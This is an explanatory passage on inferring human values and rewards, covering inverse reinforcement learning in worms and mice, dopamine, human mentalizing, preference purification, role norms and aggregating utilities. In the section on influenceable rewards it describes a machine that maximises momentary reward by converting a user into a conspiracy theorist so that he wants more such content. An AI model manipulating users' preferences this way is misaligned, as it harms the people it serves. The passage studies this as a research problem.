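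Even if Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI is needed, it may not be far off. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that the main advances behind today's models are recent. The transformer, the design they all use, dates from 2017, and training models to reason step by step dates from 2024.

Part of Byrnes's argument applies to current language models. Developers train them with rewards, and penalizing detected lies has the same flaw whether or not the model resembles a brain. The hypothalamus is less relevant to them because they learn social concepts from text before they receive any reward. Sarma and Hay's prior would work with any kind of AI, but language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about care, fear and grief, so the list may add little.

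## Combining behaviour with brain recordings

Decoding the circuits behind people's innate drives will take years, but researchers can already infer a reward from an animal's behaviour and compare it with the animal's neural activity. They can use the inferred reward to decide what to look for in the recordings, then use the recordings, or the effects of removing particular neurons, to test whether that reward corresponds to anything inside the animal.

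### Worms on a temperature gradient

The roundworm *C. elegans* remembers the temperature it has been living at. Worms that were well fed at that temperature later head for it, and worms that were starved there avoid it. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, used IRL to find out how they do this. They kept worms at 20°C, placed 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate warmer at one end, and tracked them for an hour. A worm doesn't know where it is on the plate, so the researchers described its state by the temperature and how fast the temperature is changing, both of which it can sense.

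Their model assumes that a worm tends to keep moving as it already is, and that steering has a cost. If P(s′ | s) is the probability that a worm would drift from state s to state s′ without steering, the best policy is

π(s′ | s) ∝ P(s′ | s) exp(v(s′)),

where v is the value function, with future steering costs subtracted. An observer can therefore find v by comparing where worms go with where they would have drifted. Suppose that a drifting worm would get warmer half the time and cooler half the time, and that real worms get warmer 73% of the time. Then the warmer state is worth ln(73/27) ≈ 1 more than the cooler one. If drift alone would warm the worm 60% of the time, the same behaviour implies a difference of only 0.59. Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed that a drifting worm keeps roughly the same direction, with some random variation, so their estimates depend on this being right.

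For well-fed worms, the most desirable state was a steady 20°C. They used two strategies: directed migration, in which they favoured warming below 20°C and cooling above it, and isothermal migration, in which they stayed at whatever temperature they were at. Starved worms moved away from 20°C, using only the temperature and not its rate of change. Hunger had changed both where the worms were heading and what information they used to get there, so it would have been wrong to assume that both groups had the same planner.

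Yamaguchi and colleagues then repeated the analysis on worms that lacked particular neurons. Worms without ASI neurons, which detect chemicals, still used both strategies. The researchers also tested worms with defective AFD neurons, which respond to changes in temperature, and concluded that directed migration depends on these neurons. This is better evidence than a correlation because it comes from an intervention. But AFD neurons are sensors, so a worm without them may be as attracted to 20°C as ever but unable to tell whether it is getting closer. A change in the fitted value function would then reflect lost information rather than a change in what the worm seeks.

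### Mice with changing goals

Worms on a plate have one fairly constant aim, whereas a mouse may look for water, go home and explore within a few minutes. In 2022 Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow therefore modelled the reward as a mixture of several maps, each giving rewards to different places, with weights that change smoothly over time. One of their datasets came from ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth. Water was available at one dead end, at most once every 90 seconds.

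Later models switch between separate goals instead of blending them. Jingyang Ke and colleagues (2025) let the switches depend on where the mouse is and where it has recently been, but the number of states grows quickly as the model tracks more positions. The labyrinth has 127 locations, so tracking just two positions at a time requires 127² = 16,129 states. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces these states with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of everything the mouse has done. Given three goals to fit, the method found reward functions that favoured going to the water, returning to the entrance, and exploring.

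Sheng and colleagues tested the models on paths they had not used for fitting. Their model assigned the mice's actual moves a typical probability of 52% per move (converted from log-likelihoods), compared with 48% for Ke's model and 42% for a version of their own with a single fixed reward. The fit kept improving as they allowed more goals, up to 59% with six, the most they tried, so predictive accuracy alone did not determine how many goals a mouse has. They settled on three because the gains were shrinking, the maze has two obvious events (drinking and going home), and Ke had also used three.

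A switch in the fitted reward also doesn't have to mean that the mouse wants something new. After a drink, it can't get more water for 90 seconds, so it has a reason to leave even if its taste for water never changes. One constant reward might explain its departure if the state included the time since the last drink. Similarly, when Sheng and colleagues applied their method to recordings of people steering a robot arm, it divided the movements into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling, each with its own reward function. But the operators presumably just wanted to move the object, and grasped it to do that.

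Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, treat behaviour as a changing blend of components, which avoids sharp switches. A mouse grooming its side, for example, may be combining a grooming component with a turning one. Blending suits smooth movement better, but they recover rewards only for tasks with a limited number of states and actions.

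With two animals, the observer also has to allow for what each expects the other to do. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to get a reward. Over training, one mouse in each pair came to lead and the other to follow. The researchers inferred a separate reward function for each mouse. They let these functions depend only on the two mice's positions and the distance between them, because the problem would otherwise have been badly underconstrained. In five pairs, the followers' inferred reward rose steeply when the leader was close, while the leaders' inferred reward depended mainly on their own location.

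Zhang and colleagues say they are looking for rewards compatible with the behaviour, not the unique true ones. The caution is justified, because the followers may not have enjoyed company. They were rewarded only when both mice were in the same zone, so they may have stayed close just to get the reward.

### Inferred rewards and measured dopamine

Unlike these studies of mice, *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) checked the inferred rewards against brain activity. It used data from Jeffrey Markowitz and colleagues (2023), who had filmed mice exploring an arena without any explicit reward while recording dopamine in part of the striatum. The data divide each mouse's movements into short units called syllables, such as sniffing or grooming. Markowitz and colleagues had shown that a simulated learner with the average dopamine level as its reward reproduced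 the order in which mice moved between syllables. Wu and colleagues instead tried to recover the pattern of dopamine from the order of the syllables. They used 159 sequences and ten syllables, treating the current syllable as the state and the next one as the action.

Dopamine varies from one occasion to the next, even for the same pair of syllables, so they inferred a whole distribution of rewards for each pair. Ordinary IRL can't do this because it considers only the average return. Suppose an expert always gets a return of 1, and a learner gets 0 or 2 with equal probability. The averages are equal, so a method that matches averages would treat the two as equally good. Wu and colleagues instead compare F(z), the probability that the return is at most z, and penalise a candidate reward by

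∫ max(0, F_expert(z) − F_learner(z)) dz.

The penalty is zero only if, for every threshold, the expert is at least as likely as the learner to exceed it. In the example, F_expert is 1 and F_learner is 0.5 for all z between 1 and 2, so the penalty is 0.5.

The spread of a reward affects behaviour only if the animal cares about risk. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues assumed by default that the animal judges its prospects by the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. They first tested the method on a simulated agent with two goals, one reliable and one risky. The agent went to the reliable goal in nine trials out of ten, and the method correctly inferred that both goals had high average rewards and that one of them was variable. But this inference depends on knowing the agent's attitude to risk. If rewards follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the worst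 5% average about 0.48, so an agent that judges by the worst 5% would treat this goal exactly like one that always gives 0.48. An observer could not tell from the agent's choices between goals which kind of goal it was. A wrong assumption about risk can also lower performance. On a simulated running task with a cautious expert, the method scored about 3,540 when it assumed strong caution and 445 when it assumed a strong taste for risk.

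For the mice, the correlation between the average inferred reward and the average dopamine level was about 0.3, so the inferred rewards account for about 9% of the variation in dopamine. The correlation was highest when the researchers allowed lopsided reward distributions. The shapes of these distributions also matched dopamine more closely than those from Bayesian IRL. By comparison, when Wu and colleagues applied the method to a simulated robot whose reward they knew, the correlation between the estimated and true average returns was 0.92.

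They conclude that behaviour alone can reveal details of dopamine signals. The result suggests that the order of a mouse's movements contains some information about its dopamine. But they chose lopsided distributions because dopamine was already known to vary in a lopsided way, so some of the match in shape comes from the choice of model.

The other is that dopamine resembles a reward prediction error more than a reward. If an animal has learned the values and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, its error for an action is log π(a | s) plus a number that depends only on the state. For the gym-goer, log π is −0.31 for the gym and −1.31 for the bakery, and her errors are 0.27 and −0.73, both 0.58 higher. An observer could therefore predict the differences in dopamine between a mouse's options by counting how often each syllable follows another, without inferring any rewards. Wu and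 colleagues compare only forms of IRL on these data, so the correlation may show only that mice have more dopamine during the transitions they make most often.

Wu and colleagues' method finds a distribution of rewards compatible with the behaviour, given their prior, the family of distributions they chose and their way of comparing returns. They state that they do not claim to recover a unique true reward. The match with dopamine might still favour one compatible reward over another, but only if dopamine measures reward.

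### People inferring hidden rewards

People regularly work out why others act as they do, so their brains may offer clues about how to solve the problem. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) scanned 43 people while they watched another player choose between slot machines. The three machines gave the same three foods with different probabilities, and the participants never saw which food came out. On a third of the 150 trials, they chose a machine themselves, knowing they would have to eat a food from one of these choices at the end.

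Each participant learned the food tastes of two players, who were really computer programs, and then watched them choose. One player had similar tastes to the participant and the other had very different ones, so copying would work well with the first but lead to the wrong food with the second. For example, if a player who loves crisps keeps choosing a particular machine, that machine probably gives crisps, so a participant who hates crisps should avoid it.

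The participants chose their own best machine about equally often whichever player they had watched. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) model, which inferred the machines' payouts, explained their choices better than a model that imitated the player, even when the imitation model could reverse the choices of the player with different tastes. The two models differed most on the middle-ranked machine. Participants varied widely in how often they chose it after watching the player with different tastes, and the IRL model captured much more of this variation.

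Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, tracked the value of each choice *to the player*, whether or not the participant shared the player's tastes. The researchers found no region that tracked the choice's value to the participant while they watched. Participants with a stronger signal for the player with different tastes made better use of what they had seen (correlation 0.39).

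This task is easier than the usual IRL problem. The participants already knew what the players liked and had to infer what the machines paid, whereas an assistant usually has to infer what a person likes. The players were also competent learners whose mistakes were random. The experiment shows that people can infer what the machines paid when they know what the players liked, but it doesn't show how people separate wants from mistakes when they know neither.

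Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, describe two theories of how people understand other minds. People may use rules or a causal model of how minds work, or they may imagine themselves in the other person's place. Collette and colleagues interpret their result as participants simulating what it would be like to be the player, which fits the second theory. If people do this generally, they are using their own minds as a model of the other person's planner. This is a normative assumption, and it will often be a good one because people's minds are similar. But someone who has never been tempted by a doughnut might conclude that everyone who buys one has decided it is worth it.

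### Using brain data to train machines

Mineault and colleagues list eight ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer. Some would make AI systems more robust, by copying the way the brain processes sights and sounds, or easier to inspect, by applying neuroscientists' methods to artificial networks. Others would simulate a brain, either from its detailed wiring or by training a model on recordings of brain activity and behaviour. Three concern what an AI should be trying to do:

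- infer the brain's reward and loss functions, by combining IRL with artificial networks trained on particular tasks and comparisons between species;
- fine-tune AI systems on brain data, so that they represent the world more as people do;
- train AI systems through a series of environments that imitates the course of evolution.

Mineault and colleagues describe many of these proposals as embryonic, and often found only in white papers, blog posts and short talks. Detailed simulations of whole brains are probably many years away. Simpler models would need fewer resources, but they might leave out something essential, because nobody knows in advance which features of the brain matter for safety. Mineault and colleagues also note that people fight wars, favour their own groups and are easily manipulated, so a faithful copy of a human brain would have these faults too. They recommend copying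 selected features, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate.

Fine-tuning an AI on brain recordings so that it represents things as people do might help it understand an instruction or learn a concept from a few examples. It would help less with learning what people want, because two people can have the same concept of a doughnut and differ completely in how much they want one. A model trained to predict both a person's brain activity and her behaviour would capture more about her preferences, because it would have to predict her choices, but it would be open to Christiano's objection that an accurate model also reproduces her mistakes.

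If a machine used a recording of a person's reward signal as its own reward, it would not have to predict her choices. But if the signal reflected cravings, the machine would learn to produce cravings. If the signal were a prediction error, the machine would learn to produce pleasant surprises and ignore the friends and routines she values but fully expects.

### Whether brain evidence escapes the theorem

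Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. Their theorem is about policies, so brain recordings can in principle distinguish between explanations that behaviour alone can't.

The strongest example is the gym-goer's bakery days, which the Boltzmann account treats as mistakes and Rust's account treats as good choices made for private reasons. Suppose researchers could record a signal for the value of each option as she decides. Going to the bakery was a mistake if the gym had the higher value that morning, but she had a reason to go if the bakery did.

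Experiments that change brain activity can reveal more. Watching a person shows only what her planner does with the rewards she actually has. If experimenters could change a reward inside her brain, they would also see what her planner does with a different one. If her planner were indifferent, producing the same behaviour whatever the reward, this change would not affect her behaviour. Rats that press levers for dopamine stimulation seem to refute that hypothesis. A greedy planner considers only the immediate reward, so it would not need neurons that respond to a cue for juice that arrives several seconds later.

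These arguments depend on what the signals mean. Someone could defend the indifferent planner by saying that the stimulation changed the rat's planner but not its reward. Looking more closely at the brain can't rule out the mirror-image explanation either, because it and the ordinary explanation describe the same neural activity and differ only in what counts as reward.

Applying IRL to the neurons themselves raises the same difficulty. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, treat each neuron as an agent that decides when to fire. They simulated eight neurons with the task of firing exactly two spikes in response to one input and six in response to another. From the firing alone, their method recovered these targets, and it could then predict how the other neurons would adapt if some of them died. For a network without outside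 input, the inferred reward for a pattern of firing σ is

r(σ) = nλ Σ log(p(σᵢ | the other neurons) / p(σᵢ)) + C,

where the sum runs over the n neurons, λ is the cost of carrying information, and C is a constant. If the neurons ignore one another, each logarithm is zero and every pattern has the same reward. Otherwise, the patterns with the highest rewards are those in which each neuron's state is much more likely given the others than it is on average.

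The derivation assumes that the neurons already fire in the way that best obtains the reward. This was true in the simulation because the researchers had optimised the network themselves. In a real brain, the formula could assign rewards to firing patterns that result from damage, habit or chance. Chalk and colleagues propose testing an inferred reward by checking whether it predicts how a network responds to new conditions. This would catch many errors, but not the mirror image, which would pass every such test.

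However, neuroscientists also have evidence about what brain signals mean that doesn't come from choices, such as the links between the hypothalamus's hunger neurons and the rest of the body. For hunger, these links make the mirror-image interpretation very implausible, because calling the neurons' activity "satisfaction" would make no sense given the animal's biology. This conclusion still depends on assuming that animals generally want what keeps them alive, but few people would reject that.

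That assumption is less useful for the gym-goer's decision. Suppose the value signal for the bakery really was higher on a morning when she went there, and had been lower the day before. The change might be a passing taste, which a good assistant should respect, or random variation in how her brain computes value, which it should average out. Her dopamine response might be stronger for the bakery even though she gets more pleasure from a workout, and neither might fit her plans for the year. A complete recording could measure all of these, and would reduce the choice from infinitely many reward functions to a few signals. She could then say which signal she wants an assistant to follow, but acting on her answer would require assuming that this judgement is not one of her mistakes.

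## From a fitted reward function to what people value

Suppose a reward function fits everything a smoker does, in every setting and at every price, and gives cigarettes a high reward. The smoker says he wants to stop, but he throws away his lighter on Monday and buys another on Tuesday. A reward that varies with time and place can fit this behaviour too, but it doesn't settle whether a machine should bring him cigarettes.

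Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They chose the papers from work citing four influential studies of learning from human feedback, so the finding applies more to research on that method than to IRL.

### Preferences beneath the mistakes

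One answer is that the smoker truly prefers not to smoke, and craving stops him from acting on this preference. The philosopher Hausman supports trying to recover such preferences, and calls this preference purification. Those who use it treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to infer what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

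*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes two ways to infer what people value from choices that contain errors. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel would discard choices people make when something impairs their attention or self-control, and rely on the rest. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues would model the errors and correct for them. In their example, a doctor has to treat an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey as a guide. The doctor fits a model in which people misjudge probabilities and overweight losses, then works out what the patient would choose without these distortions. Evans and colleagues use a similar method for Alice, the walker who gives in to a doughnut.

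Infante and colleagues object that purification pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this inner agent thinks, or why its preferences should be consistent. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much. But the difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, so an observer has to decide which it is before correcting the error.

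Better reasoning might not make a person's choices depend less on how the options are presented. Suppose a man called Joe picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. With Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, he would know exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct rate at which to trade one for the other. If there isn't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent, and purification, which corrects such errors, leaves his choices as they were.

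*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality. On the structural account, purification does not need an inner rational agent. Infante and colleagues acknowledge, in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. But even if purified preferences only have to be coherent, the mug remains a problem, because a student could coherently value it at $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that every version of purification relies on outside judgements, such as what counts as full information. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong's sense.

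Purification is easier to justify for the smoker than for the mug. Infante and colleagues accept that a model with two conflicting systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. His attempts are evidence about which of his choices he regards as mistakes, and an equally addicted smoker who has never tried to quit gives no such evidence.

### A person with no settled ranking

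A woman who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician may be indifferent, or she may have what *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls a preferential gap, in which she neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good. A small change in pay can distinguish the two cases. An extra $1,000 a year for the lawyer would settle the matter if she were indifferent, but if she has a preferential gap she may remain undecided, even though she would always take a legal job with the extra $1,000 over the same job without it.

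One way to represent the gap is to give each career a range of utilities instead of a single number, say 3 to 7 for law and 4 to 6 for music, and to treat her as preferring one only if its whole range lies above the other's. She is then still undecided if the range for law rises by 0.1, to 3.1–7.1. An observer could detect the gap by watching her make the choice many times, with and without the bonus, but people choose careers only a few times in their lives.

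Critics reply that gaps in a ranking leave people open to exploitation. She might swap law with the bonus for music, then music for law without the bonus, and end up worse off. She can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up. But then her choices look like those of someone with a complete ranking, and an observer will fit a utility function to them without noticing the gap. An assistant that relied on this function might steer her towards one career. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have it help her understand both options and leave the decision to her.

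### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for AI more generally. In their account, people judge options by concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, weigh these judgements against each other where they can, and then decide. A reward function records the result but not the reasons. This may be enough for buying groceries, where most people will trade quality against cost, but the weights they give to each may not apply to other decisions.

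They would therefore align each AI system with norms for its role, and the people it affects should negotiate those norms. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. An assistant should admit uncertainty about what its user wants, avoid manipulating the user, refuse to harm others, and sometimes put the user's values ahead of an immediate request. They argue that developers already do something like this, because people who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

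Even under these norms, an assistant that puts the smoker's values ahead of his requests has to infer what those values are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that assistants must learn each user's preferences, and suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Choices that someone makes after long thought then count for more. This assumption is plausible for the smoker, but it doesn't help with the undecided musician, who has already thought for a long time.

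In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object that people with bad values may negotiate bad norms. Where bribery is normal, for example, people may agree that an assistant should help with bribes. Kazeev and Phan instead propose a fixed minimum standard, that AI should be competent within the limits of accuracy, honesty and the law. They would rule out even beneficial lies, such as exaggerating someone's chances so that they keep training for a marathon. But they justify this standard by saying that people want it on reflection, which is itself an appeal to purified preferences. The standard also leaves contested goals to the user, so it doesn't settle whether to help the smoker smoke.

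Edelman and colleagues want machines to use "thick" models of value, which represent why people care about things and how their values fit together. Such a model might distinguish a wish for friendship from compulsive scrolling, even though both keep someone on the same website. They say this work is still mostly theoretical.

### Inferring values from other values

Knowing why someone values a thing also helps predict what they would want in new situations. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that most people have never done anything to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom. We can still easily guess that a stranger wouldn't want one, because a scorpion threatens things the stranger almost certainly cares about, such as health. A machine could make the same kind of inference from values it already knows.

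The proposal gives an outcome o the value

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is what the person thinks o is worth in itself, and the sum runs over the other outcomes that o makes more or less likely. In the simplest version, the impact on an outcome x is

Impact(o, x) = (V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x | o) − P(x | not o)),

with probabilities that reflect the person's own beliefs. Suppose that Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. If she cares about being vaccinated only as protection, its value to her is −100 × (0.04 − 0.10) = 6. If a new virus appears that she would mind five times as much, a vaccine with the same effect on her risk would be worth 30, and a machine can predict this before she has made any choice about the virus.

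An observer using IRL might instead conclude that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding in itself. That conclusion treats a means as an end, a mistake Marklund and colleagues warn about, and the observer would learn nothing from it about the new virus.

Working backwards from her behaviour is harder. An observer who knows only that the flu vaccine is worth 6 to her can't tell whether she values flu at −100 and expects the vaccine to lower her risk by 6 percentage points, or values it at −60 and expects a reduction of 10 points. The two explanations imply different values for guaranteed protection. She might also be getting vaccinated to protect her mother. So the method can extend known values to new situations, but it needs other evidence to find the basic values and beliefs. It also assumes that people value things by calculating expected consequences. De Font-Reaulx considers this assumption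 well supported by neuroscience, but Hayden and Niv would dispute that people usually choose this way.

The formula separates a person's values from their beliefs, so a machine could recalculate V with more accurate probabilities. If someone smokes only because he wrongly thinks it is harmless, smoking has a positive value under his beliefs but may have a negative one under accurate beliefs. The proposal does not specify which of the two values a machine should act on.

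### Which self should judge a change

A machine can also change what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues add a person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods, to the MDP. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), and the machine's action can affect the next θ as well as the next state of the world.

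Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If his AI system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Each showing is worth −100 to the original Bob and 100 to the converted one. Let doing nothing be worth 0 to both. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories is worth

−100 − 100 − 100 = −300 by his original reward,

100 + 100 + 100 = 300 by his later reward, and

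−100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if he judges each step as he feels at the time.

Adding θ to the state would turn these rewards into one fixed function, as adding glucose did for the hungry animal. But that function gives the third total, which favours converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can change once, permanently. If the average reward after the change can be higher than the best possible average without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead and maximises reward as the person feels it at each moment will cause the change.

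Judging everything by the original reward protects Bob, but it can go badly for others. Derek, an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that followed his original reward would push him into poetry and keep him there. They compare eight rules and find a serious weakness in each:

| Whose reward counts | Main weakness |
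|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Encourages the machine to make people easier to please |
| The final self's | Ignores all earlier objections, so it favours manipulation even more |
| The original self's | Can lock in old views or make the later self miserable |
| That of the selves who would have existed without the machine | Gives up on helping people improve beyond what they would have become anyway |
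| The person's at each moment, if the machine doesn't alter how they change | May leave the machine almost nothing to do |
| The person's at the next step only | Misses later harm, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes |
| One privileged self's, such as a fully informed one | Somebody has to choose that self |
| Every possible self's: all must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

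For Bob, the last rule does require inaction, because the original Bob objects to any conspiracy theories. But the same numbers could describe a child who resents music lessons and later loves them, a change many people would favour. A machine can't tell the two cases apart from the rewards alone, so it needs information about how the change came about. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that satisfying people's preferences isn't enough to distinguish respecting them from shaping what they want.

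The cause of a change also matters for how a machine should learn from it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests reweighting the data when someone's moral preferences have changed for legitimate reasons, and using methods that tolerate noise when their answers only fluctuate. Deciding which changes are legitimate again requires a normative assumption. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a general theory of whose preferences count.

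### Adding up different people's utilities

Suppose the gym-goer and her flatmate share an assistant that must plan one outing for both. She chooses the gym 73% of the time, and he chooses the bakery 88% of the time. If β is 1 for both, the gap in reward between the two options is 1 in favour of the gym for her and 2 in favour of the bakery for him, so the bakery has the higher total. But we can infer only β multiplied by the gap from their choices. If his β is 4 and hers is still 1, his gap is 0.5 and the gym wins. Using the same β for everyone therefore assumes that people who choose more consistently care more.

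The main theoretical argument for adding utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the machine does too, and that they all share the same beliefs. If the machine also prefers any option that everyone prefers, its utility function must be a weighted sum:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

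The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, because an impartial judge should imagine having an equal chance of being each person. But doubling all the flatmate's utilities, which leaves his preferences unchanged, has the same effect on the total as doubling his weight. Equal weights are therefore meaningful only once somebody has chosen a common unit for everyone's utilities.

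One possible unit sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, one person finds wearing a mask inconvenient, and another will become severely ill if the first doesn't wear one. If the only two outcomes are that the first person wears a mask or doesn't, the gap between best and worst is 1 for each person, so the inconvenience exactly cancels the illness. Most people would say the illness matters more, but they know this from what illness is like, not from how consistently either person chooses. Brain recordings don't provide a ready-made unit either, since neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex adjust their firing to the range of values on offer.

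Language model developers often combine people's judgements without explicitly choosing a unit. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, fitting one reward to many people's comparisons amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option gets one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. Suppose six people rank three answers A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A. A gets 12 points, B gets 14 and C gets 4, so B wins. If C weren't available, A would beat B by six votes to four. The result depends on which other answers are available but not on how strongly anyone prefers one answer to another.

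Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have people agree on norms than have their utilities added up. For example, most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but the agreed norms could give copyright holders a veto. Two people can accept such a rule without measuring their benefits on a common scale. But what they accept may depend on what each would get without an agreement, so someone in a weak position may accept a bad deal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore require fair bargaining conditions, or rules that nobody could reasonably reject. The gym-goer and her flatmate could take turns without knowing whose preference is stronger, but someone weighing the mask against the illness would still have to decide whose complaint was more serious.
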